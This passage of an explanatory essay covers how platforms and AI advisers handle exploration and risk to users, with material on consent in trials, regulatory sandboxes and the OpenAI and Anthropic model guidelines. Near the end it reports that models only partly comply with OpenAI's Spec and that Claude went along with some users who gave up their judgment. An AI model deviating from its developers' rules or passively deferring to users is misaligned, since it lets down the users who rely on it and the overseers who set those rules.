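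The scheme depends on her trusting the rule and reasoning correctly about it. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018) doubt that people will do this, since people may dislike advice without reasons. They propose showing each person some of the real ratings instead. The platform decides in advance who will see whose ratings, so it can't select the ones that make a product look good. Each person also sees everything that influenced the ratings she is shown, so she can take them at face value.

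In the simplest version, the platform divides early users into separate groups that see only their own group's earlier ratings, and later users see the results of all the groups. Like dividing the turnip growers' question among ten separate AIs, this keeps everyone from getting stuck on the worse option, but the groups may spend too long on options that are clearly bad. Immorlica and colleagues therefore add users who see the results of a few groups. If two options look close, some of these users will happen to see data that favors the less popular one and will test it further. If one is clearly better, they choose it. With enough layers like this, users collectively learn at nearly the best rate any algorithm could achieve, even one that could order people what to try.

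This design gives people less data, but the data is accurate, unlike AI advice to which a regulator has added noise. The evidence for the design is a set of proofs and a small numerical study, and real users may behave differently. Many could also get around it by looking up the ratings elsewhere.

Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents*, prove that a platform using information alone may never get some kinds of people to try some options. For example, no selection of reviews will persuade a vegan to try a steakhouse. They also find that a more varied group of users helps exploration if the platform knows who prefers what, because one person's result can give another a reason to try something. If the platform doesn't know, variety can make the results harder to interpret.

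### Whether the people taking the risk have agreed to it

The 2019 paper also explains that exploration raises a question of fairness, because the person who explores usually bears all of the losses while many people after her benefit. This seems fair for turnips and films, since each user explores occasionally and benefits from other people's exploration far more often. It is harder to defend for decisions that people make once, such as buying a house or choosing a cancer treatment, because the early users can't recover their losses later.

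Medical researchers also ask some people to take risks for the benefit of others. They have to tell patients that the treatment is part of an experiment, explain the known risks, and let them leave at any time. An ethics committee reviews the plan first. Many ethicists also require "equipoise", meaning that experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. The fermentation website would fail this test if A had scored 7, because it would be recommending B despite evidence that B was probably worse. Researchers running a drug trial could not justify hiding such a result from patients.

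Hiding information can be acceptable when people consent to it, as patients do in many trials when they agree not to know which treatment they are getting. A platform could ask for similar consent by telling users that about one recommendation in fifty will be for something less certain, limiting what they could lose, and letting them refuse. The platform's findings would be somewhat less accurate, because people who volunteer tend to be more adventurous than those who don't, and what suits them may not suit everyone.

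Facebook made no such request in 2012, when it changed the emotional content of 689,003 users' news feeds for a week to see whether their own posts became more positive or negative. The effects were tiny, but many people were angry when they read about the experiment in 2014. The journal that published it added a note of concern because the users may not have known enough to consent or been able to opt out.

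Regulators can also let companies test new products on a limited number of real customers, in what is called a regulatory sandbox. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened an early one in 2016. It agrees on safeguards with each company, such as a plan to compensate customers who lose money. Compensation shifts some of the risk to the company that hopes to profit. The European Union's AI Act similarly keeps companies liable for harm they cause in its sandboxes. When companies test high-risk AI in real conditions outside a sandbox, the Act generally requires participants' informed consent and a way to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions.

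Economists at the Bank for International Settlements and their colleagues found that companies raised about 15 percent more capital after entering the British sandbox. This is evidence that sandboxes help companies, but it doesn't show how the customers fared.

### What AI companies tell their assistants

General-purpose assistants deal with students, cooks and patients, so their developers need guidance that covers all of them. In its guidance, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI aimed to "maximize users' autonomy" where that was safe, and made as many rules as possible easy to override to "avoid being paternalistic".

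On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That goes further than leaving options open because, as McCord warns, people can keep their options and still lose the judgment to use them.

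Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". Under this rule, a choice engine would have to ask the user before acting.

The Spec allows an agent to pause when an action is costly and the user's wishes are unclear. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes one of the Spec's examples, an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. The question takes the user a few seconds to answer and could prevent a fraud. OpenAI also wants its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise.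 This is a sensible precaution for AI systems that run trials on people's behalf, since an agent that mistook a real task for a simulation could do real damage.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives similar advice about risky choices. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and "generally err on the side of their autonomy". Anthropic also accepts that people may rely on Claude for things they don't want to learn, such as writing code, if they would endorse this on reflection. It is different if a user has said they want to improve their own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them.

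The companies differ mainly in how they want their models to decide. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as rules of action, and Anthropic's as an emphasis on character and virtue. Both assistants should probably warn the cook about her lease, then help her with it if she insists. They might differ more over a user who has slowly handed over most of her decisions without complaint. Anthropic gives Claude more room to act on its own view of whether this is good for her, which could help someone who hasn't noticed the problem but also makes misjudgments more likely. Rules are easier for outsiders to check, though Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases.

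Neither document is evidence of how a model actually behaves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. When OpenAI tested models against earlier versions of the Spec, it found compliance of 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These are averages over the whole Spec, so a model could score well and still handle risky choices badly. Anthropic's study of real conversations also found that Claude went along with some users who gave up their judgment.

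### Four cases

Which design makes sense depends largely on whether anyone knows the answer, whether people can undo the harm, who bears it, and who learns from it.

| Case | Is the answer known? | Can the harm be undone? | Who bears it? | Who learns? | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | The rent, yes; the town's taste, no | Partly | Mostly the cook | The cook and other cooks | Warn about the rent and help her run a smaller trial |
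| Medical dose | Yes | Perhaps not | The patient | The doctor, a little | Stop the order until someone confirms it |
| Student's proof | Yes | Yes | The student | The student | Let her try, then give hints |
| New treatment | No | Perhaps not | The first patients | Later patients | Help make the trial safer and leave consent to the patients |

An adviser can sometimes improve the answers. The cook's lease binds her for ten years, but an AI could suggest that she ask for the right to leave after one. If the landlord agreed, she could still find out whether the town likes her food while risking much less of her savings. She might have to pay somewhat higher rent in return.

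If a doctor orders 10 mg of a drug instead of 1 mg, the patient bears the harm, and an alert could teach the doctor almost everything the mistake would. This is the strongest case for blocking a mistake, but doctors still need a quick way to override the block. Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert that almost completely blocked orders for a dangerous combination of the blood thinner warfarin and an antibiotic, in a randomized trial of 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. Clinicians who got the alert dropped the order 57 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the others. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

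The student with the formula for primes is at the other extreme. She loses some time to her error but can correct it completely, and finding the counterexample is the point of the exercise. An AI should let her believe the claim for a while and give her a hint before she gets discouraged. If she were checking a formula for a bridge due to open the next day, it should tell her about the error immediately.

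Even when nobody knows whether a new treatment will work, people may know how to limit the harm if it doesn't. In March 2006, researchers in London gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, about ten minutes apart. Animal tests had not predicted any serious reaction. All six men were ill within about 90 minutes and later suffered organ failure. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. The first dose was a trial of a drug whose effect was unknown, but giving it to the other five men before seeing how the first reacted was an avoidable mistake. Waiting two hours would have revealed the danger after one injury instead of six. An AI reviewing the plan could have pointed this out without knowing anything more about the drug.
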